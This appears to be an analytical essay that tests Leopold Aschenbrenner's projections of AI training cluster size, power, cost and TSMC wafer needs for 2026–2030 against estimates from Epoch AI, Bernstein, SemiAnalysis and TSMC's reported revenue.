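A data centre can run many jobs for several customers at once, so a single training cluster may occupy only part of it. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, so the largest single cluster there may be well below 1.5 million H100e. OpenAI is the only user that Epoch lists for Abilene, but nobody outside the company knows how much of the site a single training run occupies. The 2026 row is a fair description of the largest sites, but it may be somewhat too high for the largest clusters.

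Announced capacity can far exceed the hardware in operation. In January 2026 Musk called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt training cluster and expected it to reach 1.5 GW by April, as the Kyrgyz news site 24.KG reported in *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений*. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster held the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s in January, which would need 330 MW with cooling, and about 560,000 in April. It passed a gigawatt of IT power only in November.

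The company's total is easier to reconcile with its power supply. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, put the planned total at 1.44 million, which implies about 780,000 were already running in late September. SpaceX reported 1.7 GW of computing capacity for the end of that month, or 2.2 kW per GPU. That figure fits a fleet of mostly Blackwells, counted as packages, with some older chips. If the additional 660,000 are also Blackwells, they will need about 1.9 GW with cooling, more than the 1.2 GW power plant the company is building can supply.

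The choice of chip can change the ratio of computing speed to power as much as a new generation does. New Carlisle has less computing speed than Abilene despite drawing 26% more IT power, because Amazon filled it with its own Trainium2 chips. Huawei's site at Horinger in China holds about 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power, most of it in Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. That is 2.1 kW per H100e, or 2.6 times the figure for Abilene. A cluster of 10 million H100e built on those chips would need 21 GW before cooling.

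### The rows for 2028 and 2030

Aschenbrenner's 1 kW per H100e should become too high as newer chips replace Blackwell. Epoch AI's *Estimation* assumes that computing speed per watt will keep rising by 26% a year, while Berg and Ho assume 40%. OpenAI's fleet gives a rough check on both. The company disclosed 0.2 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100e, or 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1 kW each. Computing speed per watt therefore rose by about a third each year, although the conversion relies on chip specifications and the first power figure has only one significant digit.

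The first buildings at Abilene opened in 2025. If efficiency improves by 26% a year from there, 10 million H100e would need 5.8 GW in 2028, and if it improves by 40% a year, they would need 4.2 GW. Epoch AI projects much the same efficiency for the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, with 4.2 million H100e on 2 GW by the end of 2028. This projection adds little independent support because Epoch AI based it on the efficiency trend. Still, a cluster of 10 million H100e would probably need about half of Aschenbrenner's 10 GW.

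That makes the 2028 row easier to reach, but the sites under construction are still smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest site expected to be complete in 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2.3 GW of IT power, or about 3 GW with cooling. OpenAI has agreed to lease a larger site in Ohio, with 4.25 GW at first and possibly 8 GW later, as Gulf News reported in *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US*. At Epoch's projected efficiency for Shackelford, 4.25 GW would run about 9 million H100e and 8 GW about 17 million. OpenAI expects construction jobs at the Ohio site over six years, so the full site is unlikely to be running in 2028.

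Berg and Ho supposed that the US government would pool the country's AI chips and spend as large a share of national output on the project as it spent on the Apollo programme at its peak. They projected that by the end of 2027 the project would have about 27 million H100e, which it could use for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. They compared this projection with Aschenbrenner's and concluded that a data centre of the size expected for about 2028 could train a model ten times larger than he had estimated.

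The larger number of chips explains only part of that difference. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so a cluster 1,000 times as large, as in the 2028 row, would perform 2.1 × 10²⁸ in a run of the same length. Berg and Ho count 2.7 times as many H100e as Aschenbrenner's row, and training in 8-bit numbers doubles the operations per chip. The remaining factor of about 1.8 probably comes from rounding in Aschenbrenner's figure for the GPT-4 cluster and from differences in the length and efficiency of the run.

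Berg and Ho estimate that their 27 million H100e would need only 7.4 GW, or 3.6 million H100e per gigawatt. That looks too optimistic. They multiplied the rated power by 0.4, the fraction of peak speed they expect the chips to reach in training, but a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of electricity, and a power connection has to carry the maximum load. Epoch AI finds that data centres typically consume 60–80% of their capacity on average, which would raise the estimate to between 11 and 15 GW. Without any discount, it is 18.5 GW, or 1.5 million H100e per gigawatt.

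The same efficiencies can be applied to the 2030 row, with its 100 million H100e and 100 GW:

| Assumption | Power per H100e | Power for 100 million H100e | H100e on 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 1 kW | 100 GW | 100 million |
| Blackwell, as at Abilene | 1.16 kW | 116 GW | 86 million |
| Berg and Ho's chips, without the discount | 0.69 kW | 69 GW | 146 million |
| Rubin, by 8-bit speed | ~0.57 kW | ~57 GW | ~180 million |
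| Epoch's projection for Shackelford | 0.48 kW | 48 GW | 210 million |
| Abilene, improving 26% a year to 2030 | 0.37 kW | 37 GW | 270 million |
| Abilene, improving 40% a year to 2030 | 0.22 kW | 22 GW | 460 million |

If efficiency follows either trend to 2030, the cluster would need between a fifth and two-fifths of the power in Aschenbrenner's table. The last two rows extend the trend five years beyond a measured site, and most of the recent improvement came from shorter number formats. Continuing to shorten them for training would at some point make the models worse. If the improvement stopped with Rubin, the cluster would need about 57 GW, or more than 100 GW if its owner trained in 16-bit numbers.

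Aschenbrenner anticipated such a gain. He wrote that if chips became unexpectedly efficient, he would expect companies to use the same power and get more computing from it. His higher estimate for the trillion-dollar cluster, 316 million H100e, would fit on 100 GW if each H100e used 0.32 kW, which is between the two trend rows. That estimate and the 100 GW figure can therefore both be right in 2030, but only if efficiency keeps improving for the rest of the decade.

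His reply also implies a different number of physical chips. A company that filled 100 GW would install about 20 million Rubins, whereas 100 million H100e is 11 million Rubins by 8-bit speed or 25 million by 16-bit speed. It would install fewer chips if it used later ones that draw more than 5 kW each.

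## How many accelerators the projected budgets would buy

A budget also limits how many accelerators a cluster can hold. The limit depends on the cost of one H100e, including its share of the building, power supply and network, and Aschenbrenner's two tables imply different costs. The cluster table implies $50,000 per H100e in 2022 ($500 million for 10,000) and $10,000 in 2030 ($1 trillion for 100 million). The industry table implies $15,000 to $30,000 in 2024 ($150 billion for 5–10 million), and the cost stays near $20,000 until 2030.

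For the years in between, the cluster table gives costs such as "tens of billions", which are precise only to within a factor of ten. The third column below fills them in, starting from $50,000 in 2024 and applying the 35% yearly gain in computing per dollar that Aschenbrenner assumes.

| Year | Cluster table, as printed | Cluster table, 35% a year from 2024 | Industry table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50,000 | – | – |
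| 2024 | $10,000–100,000 | $50,000 | $15,000–30,000 |
| 2026 | $10,000–100,000 | $27,000 | ~$21,000 |
| 2028 | $10,000–100,000 | $15,000 | ~$20,000 |
| 2030 | $10,000 or more | $8,300 | $16,000–20,000 |

An H100e for the largest cluster therefore costs about 2.5 times as much as the industry average in 2024 and 50–60% as much in 2030. At the industry table's prices, the 100 million H100e of the 2030 cluster would cost $1.6–2 trillion instead of $1 trillion. At the cluster table's price, the industry's $8 trillion for 2030 would buy 800 million H100e, which at one kilowatt each would need 165% of US electricity production, compared with 100% in the industry table.

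The difference in 2024 probably comes from the investment estimate. If Nvidia sells 5 million chips for $100 billion, and chips make up about half of data-centre spending, then Nvidia-based data centres alone cost nearly $200 billion, or about $40,000 a chip. Aschenbrenner's estimate is $150 billion, the middle of his range, and it also covers other companies' chips. The difference in 2030 arises because computing gets steadily cheaper in the cluster table but hardly at all in the industry table, where investment grows 53-fold from 2024 to 2030 and shipments grow about 65-fold.

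### Thirty-five per cent a year

With gains of 35% a year, the 2030 cluster in Situational Awareness costs about $450 billion if the gains start in 2022 and about $830 billion if they start in 2024.

The later start makes Aschenbrenner's figure plausible. He values the GPT-4 cluster at $25,000 per H100, a 2024 price that already includes the gains up to that year. He also expects data centres to become more expensive because their owners will have to build new power plants, and he estimates that gas plants for 100 GW would cost about $100 billion. Adding that brings the total to about $930 billion, close enough to a trillion for a rough calculation.

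For the cluster to cost exactly $1 trillion, compute per dollar would have to rise 31% a year from 2024. Aschenbrenner estimates that it rose 1.5-fold from the A100 to the H100, which is 22% a year over a two-year generation. After six more years at that pace, the cluster would cost about $1.5 trillion. In his more optimistic case, a trillion dollars buys 316 million H100e, which requires a price of about $3,200 each and a 58% annual gain in compute per dollar.

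### The cost of a gigawatt

Comparing the dollar figures with the power and wafer figures reveals a harder problem. The cost of an H100e falls fivefold in the cluster table, but Aschenbrenner keeps its power at one kilowatt and the number of H100s per wafer at 35. A gigawatt therefore always powers a million H100e, and the cluster cost per gigawatt falls from $50 billion to $10 billion. The cluster cost per wafer of chips likewise falls from $1.75 million to $350,000.

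Computing usually becomes cheaper because engineers get more operations out of each wafer and each watt. Aschenbrenner's constants include neither gain, so the owner of the 2030 cluster would buy as much silicon, electrical equipment and cooling per H100e as in 2024, at a fifth of the price.

Lower chip prices could account for part of the fall in cost per H100e. Aschenbrenner mentions "margin compression", meaning that competition would force Nvidia to accept less profit on each chip. The chip makes up $25,000 of the $50,000 cost of an H100e. Even if the chips were free, everything else would still cost $2.5 trillion for 100 million H100e.

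Selling at cost is a more useful limit. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 73.4% in its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), which is the share of sales left after the direct cost of the products. At that margin, a $25,000 chip costs Nvidia about $6,700. If Nvidia sold its chips at that price, a cluster would cost $31,700 per H100e. Aschenbrenner notes that Nvidia receives a little over 60% of the cluster's cost if its networking equipment is included, and selling that at cost too would lower the figure to about $28,000. The 2030 cluster would still cost $2.8–3.2 trillion. Giving up all of Nvidia's gross profit would achieve only about half of the fall from $50,000 to $10,000 per H100e.

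Nvidia's suppliers have less revenue to give up than Nvidia does. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that chip foundries, memory makers and makers of factory equipment each receive only 3–4% of what a data centre costs. Epoch AI estimates that the components of all the AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost about $52 billion in 2025, roughly what Nvidia's data-centre division sold in a single quarter of that year.

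Nvidia's margin has not shrunk since 2024 in a way that helps buyers. It was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and RTTNews' *NVIDIA Q3 Profit More Than Doubles* (2026) reports a company forecast of 71–72% for the next quarter. Memory costs are also rising. Epoch AI estimates that memory grew from 52% of component spending on AI chips at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers have reached $390 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. If Nvidia's margin falls because memory costs more, its customers save nothing. Aschenbrenner also allowed for chips becoming more expensive as they became scarce.

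### What builders pay

Aschenbrenner's starting price of $50,000 per H100-equivalent (H100e) was about right. BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion, including all its hardware. The cluster's 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs equal about 275,000 H100e, which works out to about $47,000 each.

For newer sites, cost estimates range from about $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts a typical data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Per gigawatt of total power, which is what Aschenbrenner counts, the cost is closer to $30 billion. About $10 billion of that is for the building, cooling and electrical equipment, which would use up the cluster table's whole 2030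 budget per gigawatt and leave nothing for chips. Construction is cheaper in China, at $5.5–6.5 million per megawatt according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, but that would still leave only about $4 billion per gigawatt for chips, servers and networks.

Bernstein also expects a gigawatt of Rubin to cost $47 billion, according to 許 in *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*. About $32 billion of that is for 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, and about $15 billion is for land, buildings, substations and cooling. The gigawatt is total power, since the racks would draw 220 kilowatts each, or 780 MW together, leaving 220 MW for cooling and losses. At 72 Rubins per rack, the site would have about 256,000 of them. That works out to 3.9 kilowatts of total power per Rubin, at the low end of the range inferred above from CoreWeave's test.

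Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, gave higher figures. In June he said the cost per gigawatt had risen from $20–30 billion to $50–60 billion and would soon reach $80–100 billion, according to El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una ‘fábrica de IA’?* (2026). At a later conference in Berlin he put it at $50 billion, including land, power, the building, computing equipment and cooling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. Huang was selling the most expensive part, but the plans of Nvidia's customers imply similar costs. By the spring of 2026, Stargate had about 7 GW planned for more than $400 billion, according to Quartz (2026), or about $57 billion per gigawatt.

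Nvidia's sales per gigawatt have risen with each generation. In 2025, Huang estimated them at $20–25 billion for the H100's generation and about $30 billion for Blackwell, with Rubin higher still. Without Nvidia's gross profit, Blackwell equipment for one gigawatt would cost about $8 billion. Adding Epoch AI's figure of $14 billion for the rest of the site would bring the total to $22 billion, still more than twice the cost per gigawatt implied by the cluster table for 2030.

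Sources disagree about what the usual cost per gigawatt includes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, calculated that 100 GW would cost $5 trillion at current prices. His guest Dylan Patel (no relation), the founder of SemiAnalysis, answered that the usual $40–50 billion per gigawatt covers only servers and networks. Bernstein and Epoch AI both estimate less than $50 billion per gigawatt with buildings included. Dylan Patel expected the world to spend $7–10 trillion in a year when it installed 100 GW, but that sum includes buildings and power plants for larger additions in later years. The owner of a single cluster wouldn't have to pay for those.

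### What tenants pay

Rental prices give a check on construction costs that doesn't rely on a list of parts. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), Dwarkesh Patel quoted $10–13 billion a year to rent a gigawatt. If a gigawatt cost $10 billion to build, the owner would recover the price in about a year, and competitors would undercut the rent.

The rents make more sense when compared with the higher construction costs. Epoch AI estimates that a large cloud company spends about $8.5 billion a year to own and run a gigawatt of IT equipment, with the cost of hardware and buildings spread over their working lives. The figure rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Bernstein's numbers give a similar annual total for Rubin, with $7.9 billion of depreciation on a six-year schedule and $1.3 billion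 for electricity.

Aschenbrenner valued the GPT-4 cluster at two to three years' rent. By the same method, a gigawatt that rents for $10–13 billion a year is worth $20–39 billion. This overlaps with the lower estimates of construction cost and is at least twice the $10 billion in his 2030 row. By August 2026, Dylan Patel was describing deals in which SpaceX rented out computing capacity for $25–40 million per megawatt a year, compared with the usual $10–15 million. For one year, $1 trillion would rent 67–100 GW at the usual price or 25–40 GW at SpaceX's prices.

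### What a trillion dollars buys

The table below divides $1 trillion by these construction costs, using total power throughout. The first three rows are Aschenbrenner's figures at one kilowatt per H100e.

| Basis | Cost per GW | Power | Packages | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster table, 2030 | $10 billion | 100 GW | – | 100 million |
| Industry table | ~$20 billion | 50 GW | – | 50 million |
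| Cluster table, H100s at the 2024 price | $50 billion | 20 GW | 20 million | 20 million |
| Blackwell (Epoch AI) | ~$30 billion | 33 GW | 11 million | 29 million |
| Rubin (Bernstein), 8-bit speed | $47 billion | 21 GW | 5.4 million | 48 million |
| Rubin (Bernstein), 16-bit speed | $47 billion | 21 GW | 5.4 million | 22 million |

With 2026 hardware, a trillion dollars would buy 21–33 GW and 22–48 million H100 equivalents. Even the high end of each range is less than half of the 2030 cluster. A complete Rubin installation costs about $184,000 per package, compared with $88,000 for Blackwell, so the same money buys about half as many accelerators.

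Measured by 8-bit speed, the cost of an H100e is falling about as fast as Aschenbrenner supposed, from $50,000 for H100s in 2024 to about $21,000 for Rubin, which Bernstein expects companies to deploy on a large scale in 2027. Compute per dollar therefore rises 34% a year. Bernstein puts the price of a Rubin rack only about 14% above that of a Blackwell rack, for 3.5 times the 8-bit speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100e on Rubin still costs about $45,000, so a company that trained in that format would have gained almost nothing since 2024.

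Microsoft's larger Fairwater site supports the 8-bit figure. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that it would hold 5 million H100e when complete and cost upwards of $100 billion, or at least $20,000 per H100e. Ten million H100e at that price would cost $200 billion, which agrees with the "hundreds of billions" in Aschenbrenner's 2028 row. Elsewhere in the chapter he gives $100 billion or more for the same 10 GW cluster, which is probably too low unless he meant well over that amount. The "tens of billions" in the 2026 row also fits Colossus 2, which had cost about $35.8 billion by Epoch AI's estimate.

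If the cost of 8-bit performance kept falling by a quarter a year (a 34% annual gain in performance per dollar), an H100e would cost about $8,600 in 2030 and 100 million would cost $860 billion. Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion and 100 million H100e could then both be right, but his 100 GW would be far too high, because $1 trillion builds 20 GW at $50 billion per gigawatt. Fitting 100 million H100e into 20 GW would require 0.2 kilowatts each, slightly better than the 0.22 kilowatts that chips would reach in 2030 if efficiency improved 40% a year from Blackwell's level. If it improved 26% a year, 20 GW would hold 54 million. A 100 GW cluster would cost $3–5 trillion at current prices. Building one for $1 trillion would mean spending $10 billion per gigawatt, a price no builder has come near.

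Rising costs could reduce the count further. If a gigawatt cost the $80–100 billion that Huang predicted, $1 trillion would buy 10–12.5 GW. That capacity would hold between 27 and 58 million H100e in 2030, depending on which efficiency trend continued.

ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* describes a lower projection, from an Epoch AI study of 500 systems. Performance in the study doubled every nine months, and the price of a single data centre could reach $200 billion within a few years. Doubling every nine months is growth of about 2.5 times a year, compared with 3.2 times in the cluster table. At the slower rate, 100,000 H100e in 2024 would grow to 26 million in 2030. A trillion dollars would already come close to buying a Rubin cluster of that size, even measured by 16-bit performance.

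The same correction applies to the industry table. At $50 billion per gigawatt, its $8 trillion for 2030 would buy 160 GW of capacity, about a third of current US electricity production. Under the two efficiency trends, that capacity could power 430–740 million H100e, which agrees with Aschenbrenner's "many hundreds of millions" without taking all of the country's electricity.

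## The logic wafers one cluster needs

Every accelerator starts as one or more logic dies on a silicon wafer, and TSMC can process only a limited number of wafers a year. The share of that output a cluster would take depends on how many good dies each wafer yields and how many wafers the industry makes. Aschenbrenner used 35 H100s per wafer and about 3 million wafers a year, and concluded that one year of TSMC's leading-edge output could supply the trillion-dollar cluster. That conclusion depends on which wafers count as leading-edge and which chips fill the cluster.

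### Dies on a round wafer

Engineers estimate how many whole dies fit on a wafer with a short formula, in which d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die:

N = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second term subtracts the dies cut off at the wafer's edge, and equals the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die of area A. For an H100, d is 300 mm and A is 814 mm². The first term is 70,686 / 814 = 86.8 and the second is 942 / 40.3 = 23.4, which leaves about 63 whole dies.

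More than a quarter of the wafer's area therefore goes to waste at the edge. Smaller dies waste less. About 300 dies a quarter of the H100's size would fit on a wafer, with the same total area as 75 H100 dies.

Epoch AI leaves out the outer 3 mm of the wafer in its calculations, which reduces the usable diameter to 294 mm and the count to 60. The formula also ignores the exact shape of the die and the narrow saw lanes between dies, so either count could be off by one or two.

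### Faulty dies and partly disabled ones

The simplest model of yield assumes that faults land on the wafer at random. If there are D faults per square centimetre, a die of area A has A × D faults on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−AD). If D is 0.1, a round figure for a process that has been in production for some years, the H100's 8.14 square centimetres carry 0.81 faults on average. About 44% of the dies would then have no faults, giving 28 good dies per wafer. At the same fault rate, 82% of dies a quarter of the size would have no faults.

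Nvidia can also sell many of the faulty dies. The H100's design has 144 processing blocks, but the server version uses only 132, so a die with a few bad blocks can still be used in it. A plug-in version needs only 114. Faults elsewhere on the die, such as in the circuits that connect it to memory, are harder to work around. If r is the share of faults that Nvidia can work around by switching off blocks, the yield becomes e^(−(1−r)AD).

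| Share of faults Nvidia can work around | Yield | H100s per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 28 |
| Half | 67% | 42 |
| 70% | 78% | 49 |

Aschenbrenner's 35 is 56% of the 63 candidates. At the same fault rate, that implies Nvidia could work around only a little over a quarter of the faults. Epoch AI puts yields on advanced processes at 50–85%, with larger dies at the lower end, which gives 30 to 51 H100s from its 60 candidates. The H100's die is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so a figure near the bottom of that range is reasonable. Failed packaging destroys a further 1–5% of the dies. The 35 is more likely to be too low than too high, and if it is too low, a cluster would need fewer wafers.

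At 35 H100s per wafer, a cluster of 10 million needs 286,000 wafers and a cluster of 100 million needs 2.86 million. Epoch AI's range of yields gives 200,000–330,000 wafers for the smaller cluster and 2.0–3.3 million for the larger.

The wafers are cheap compared with the rest of the cluster. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges about $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer, or $500 for each good H100 die. At that price, the logic dies for 100 million H100s would cost about $50 billion, which is 5% of a trillion dollars.

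In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner describes a TSMC "Gigafab" that costs around $20 billion and starts 100,000 wafers a month. Making 100 million H100s for one cluster would take the full output of 2.4 Gigafabs for a year. His industry table implies about 12 million wafers a year in 2030, which is 9 million more than he thought TSMC could make in 2024. Making the additional wafers would take seven or eight new Gigafabs, though he writes that TSMC would need dozens.

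A smaller typical factory would explain the difference. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims*, a modern leading-edge plant usually starts about 20,000 wafers a month. Nine million more wafers a year would take 38 such plants, which would cost $1–1.3 trillion at the $25–35 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for a 2 nm plant. Aschenbrenner's total of more than $1 trillion also has to cover memory and packaging plants.

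### What counts as leading-edge

Aschenbrenner's 3 million wafers a year cover only TSMC's 5 and 3 nm processes. Including its 7 nm lines, at 150,000 wafers a month, would raise the total to 4.8 million. The 2030 cluster would take 95% of the 5 and 3 nm output, or 60% of the total with 7 nm included. His claim that the trillion-dollar cluster needs about 100% of TSMC's output therefore holds only for 3 and 5 nm, although his footnote also calculates a total that includes 7 nm.

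The narrower definition suits AI chips better. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 on 7 nm, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell generations use variants of the 5 nm process, and that Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's sixth-generation TPU also use 5 nm. Google's seventh-generation TPU and AMD's MI350 use 3 nm. A company could still design an accelerator for 7 nm, but it would get less computing from each wafer, so a 7 nm wafer shouldn't count as equal to a 5 nm one.

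An even stricter reading would count only capacity on the process a given chip uses. TSMC's 5 nm capacity was 1.8 million wafers a year on Aschenbrenner's figures, and 100 million H100s would take 159% of it. The processes aren't completely separate, though. In NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says the company is converting some 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and coordinating its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines to raise total output. Given enough time, TSMC could move part of its 5 nm capacity to whichever chip was in demand.

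TSMC's total output is much larger than any of these figures. Tom's Hardware puts it at 15 million wafers for 2025, counted in 300 mm equivalents and including many made on outdated processes. The 2030 cluster's 2.86 million wafers are 19% of that total, but TSMC could not have made H100s on most of the other wafers.

Newer processes also change what the term covers. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm at the end of 2025, and the process brought in 8% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in March that 2 nm could make only mobile chips so far and that AI chips would follow. The counts below therefore leave out 2 nm. TSMC's own category of "advanced technologies" runs from 7 nm to 2 nm.

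### Estimating output from TSMC's revenue

Aschenbrenner's figure of 3 million wafers is TSMC's capacity, the number it could make if its lines ran full, and it includes 3 nm lines that were still growing towards 100,000 wafers a month. The number of wafers TSMC actually shipped is a better measure, but the company doesn't publish it by process.

Epoch AI estimates the world's output of 3 nm wafers in a dataset released with *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC reports each quarter how much of its wafer revenue came from each process, and Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers, which is about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes 90% of the world's wafers at 5 nm and below, so it divides by 0.9 to get about 445,000 worldwide.

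The quarterly figures add up to 2.5 million wafers worldwide at 3 and 5 nm in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. TSMC accounted for 2.25 million of the 2024 wafers, a quarter less than Aschenbrenner's figure. Most of the shortfall is in 3 nm, where TSMC averaged about 59,000 wafers a month over the year and reached 100,000 only in the last quarter. Aschenbrenner correctly anticipated that rate but applied it to the whole year.

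Prices are the weakest part of the method. Epoch AI puts the price of a 3 nm wafer at $17,000 to $22,000, the price of a 5 nm wafer at $16,000 to $19,000, and TSMC's share of world capacity at 85% to 95%. The top of all three ranges gives a 2025 total of 3.3 million wafers, and the bottom gives 4.6 million. The 2030 cluster could therefore need the equivalent of 63% to 86% of 2025 output, although the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

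SemiAnalysis estimates TSMC's 2025 shipments of 3 nm wafers at 1.19 million, and Epoch AI estimates them at 1.28 million. Epoch AI's figure may be higher because it assumes a single price of $20,000 per wafer for the whole year, which would overcount wafers if customers paid more on average. Epoch AI considers its annual totals more reliable than its quarterly ones.

TSMC has reported three quarters of 2026, so the method can be extended to them. In the last quarter of 2025, 3 nm revenue was $8.01 billion, or 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue. Wafer revenue was therefore $28.6 billion, about 85% of total revenue. The table below applies that 85% to each quarter of 2026 and keeps Epoch AI's wafer prices, except in the last row. The revenue and shares come from TrendForce (2026) for the first quarter, TSMC (2026) for the second and The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9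 billion* (2026) for the third.

| Quarter of 2026 | TSMC revenue | 3 nm share of wafer revenue | 5 nm share | 3 nm wafers | 5 nm wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $35.9 billion | 25% | 36% | 381,000 | 628,000 |
| Second | $40.2 billion | 30% | 33% | 513,000 | 644,000 |
| Third, same prices | $46.7 billion | 33% | 28% | 655,000 | 635,000 |
| Third, 3 nm price up 15% | $46.7 billion | 33% | 28% | 570,000 | 635,000 |

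The second-quarter figure for 3 nm is 171,000 wafers a month, which is within the 160,000–175,000 range that TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) gave for capacity in that quarter. The third-quarter figure at the old price is 218,000 a month. This is too high, because suppliers expect capacity to be a little over 180,000 a month at the end of the year, according to UDN's *台積電先進製程大擴產 明年計畫曝光 營收將續寫新高* (2026). The 15% price rise that TechNode expected would lower the figure to 190,000, so TSMC probably did charge more in the second half.

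TSMC expects fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3–54.3 billion, about 14% more than in the third, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Its 2 nm output is growing fast. The estimate here assumes that 2 nm accounts for the increase and that 3 and 5 nm shipments stay at their third-quarter level. TSMC would then ship 4.6 million 3 and 5 nm wafers in 2026, and the world would make about 5.1 million. If prices had not risen and the fourth quarter had the same mix as the third, the world total would be 5.5 million.

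| Source of the wafer count | 3 nm (millions) | 5 nm (millions) | Total (millions) | Share taken by 2.86 million wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, TSMC capacity in 2024 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Epoch AI, world output in 2024 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 115% |
| Epoch AI, world output in 2025 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 75% |
| World output in 2026, estimated as above | 2.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 56% |

Epoch AI's data also supports Aschenbrenner's estimate for 2024, when he expected AI chips to use 150,000 to 300,000 wafers. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 180,000 that year, or about 7% of advanced logic output.

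### Blackwell and Rubin

The 2028 and 2030 clusters will use newer chips than the H100, and these get more computing from each wafer. Blackwell and Rubin both have two compute dies per package. Tom's Hardware reports that Bernstein uses about 825 mm² for each GPU die, and at that size the formula gives 62 candidate dies per wafer, one fewer than for the H100. With Aschenbrenner's 35 good dies per wafer for every chip, which keeps the results comparable, a wafer supplies 17.5 Blackwell or Rubin packages.

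Matching the compute of 10 million H100s takes about 4 million Blackwells in Nvidia's racks. Their 8 million dies need 229,000 wafers, a fifth fewer than the H100s would need. The reduction is small because TSMC makes both chips on the same family of processes, and a Blackwell die is only about 25% faster than an H100.

Rubin saves many more wafers, especially if chips are compared by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Measured by 16-bit speed, 10 million H100e equals 2.5 million Rubins, which require 5 million dies, or 143,000 wafers. Measured by 8-bit speed, it equals 1.1 million Rubins, which require 65,000 wafers.

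| Chip | Process | H100e per wafer | Wafers for 10 million H100e | Wafers for 100 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 nm | 35 | 286,000 | 2.86 million |
| Blackwell | 5 nm | 44 | 229,000 | 2.29 million |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 3 nm | 71 | 143,000 | 1.43 million |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 3 nm | 155 | 65,000 | 0.65 million |

TSMC makes Rubin's compute dies on 3 nm, so a stricter comparison uses only 3 nm wafers. The 16-bit count requires 1.43 million wafers, which equals the world's 3 nm output in 2025 and about 63% of it in 2026. The 8-bit count requires 45% of the 2025 output and 29% of the 2026 output.

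A 3 nm wafer made into Google's Ironwood chips provides more 16-bit computing power than one made into Rubins, but less 8-bit. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports a SemiAnalysis calculation that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers used for smartphones would make about 700,000 Rubins or 1.5 million Ironwoods. The Ironwoods would amount to 3.5 million H100e, and the Rubins to 2.8 million in 16-bit and 6.2 million in 8-bit.

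The counts in the table cover compute dies only. A rack also contains ordinary processors, switches and network chips, and TSMC makes many of those on its advanced processes.

### Wafers per gigawatt

Two published counts start from power and include some of those other chips. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Rubins takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm and 6,000 of 5 nm, plus memory wafers. Bernstein analysed Terafab, Elon Musk's proposed chip factory, which is eventually meant to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power. Tom's Hardware reports that Bernstein calculated this would take 25.116 million logic wafers a year, plus memory wafers. That is 1.7 times the number of wafers of all kinds that TSMC shipped in 2025, and works out to about 25,000 per gigawatt.

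Aschenbrenner's figures of one million H100-equivalents per gigawatt and 35 per wafer imply about 28,600 wafers per gigawatt. Bernstein's estimate is close to his, and Patel's is more than twice as high.

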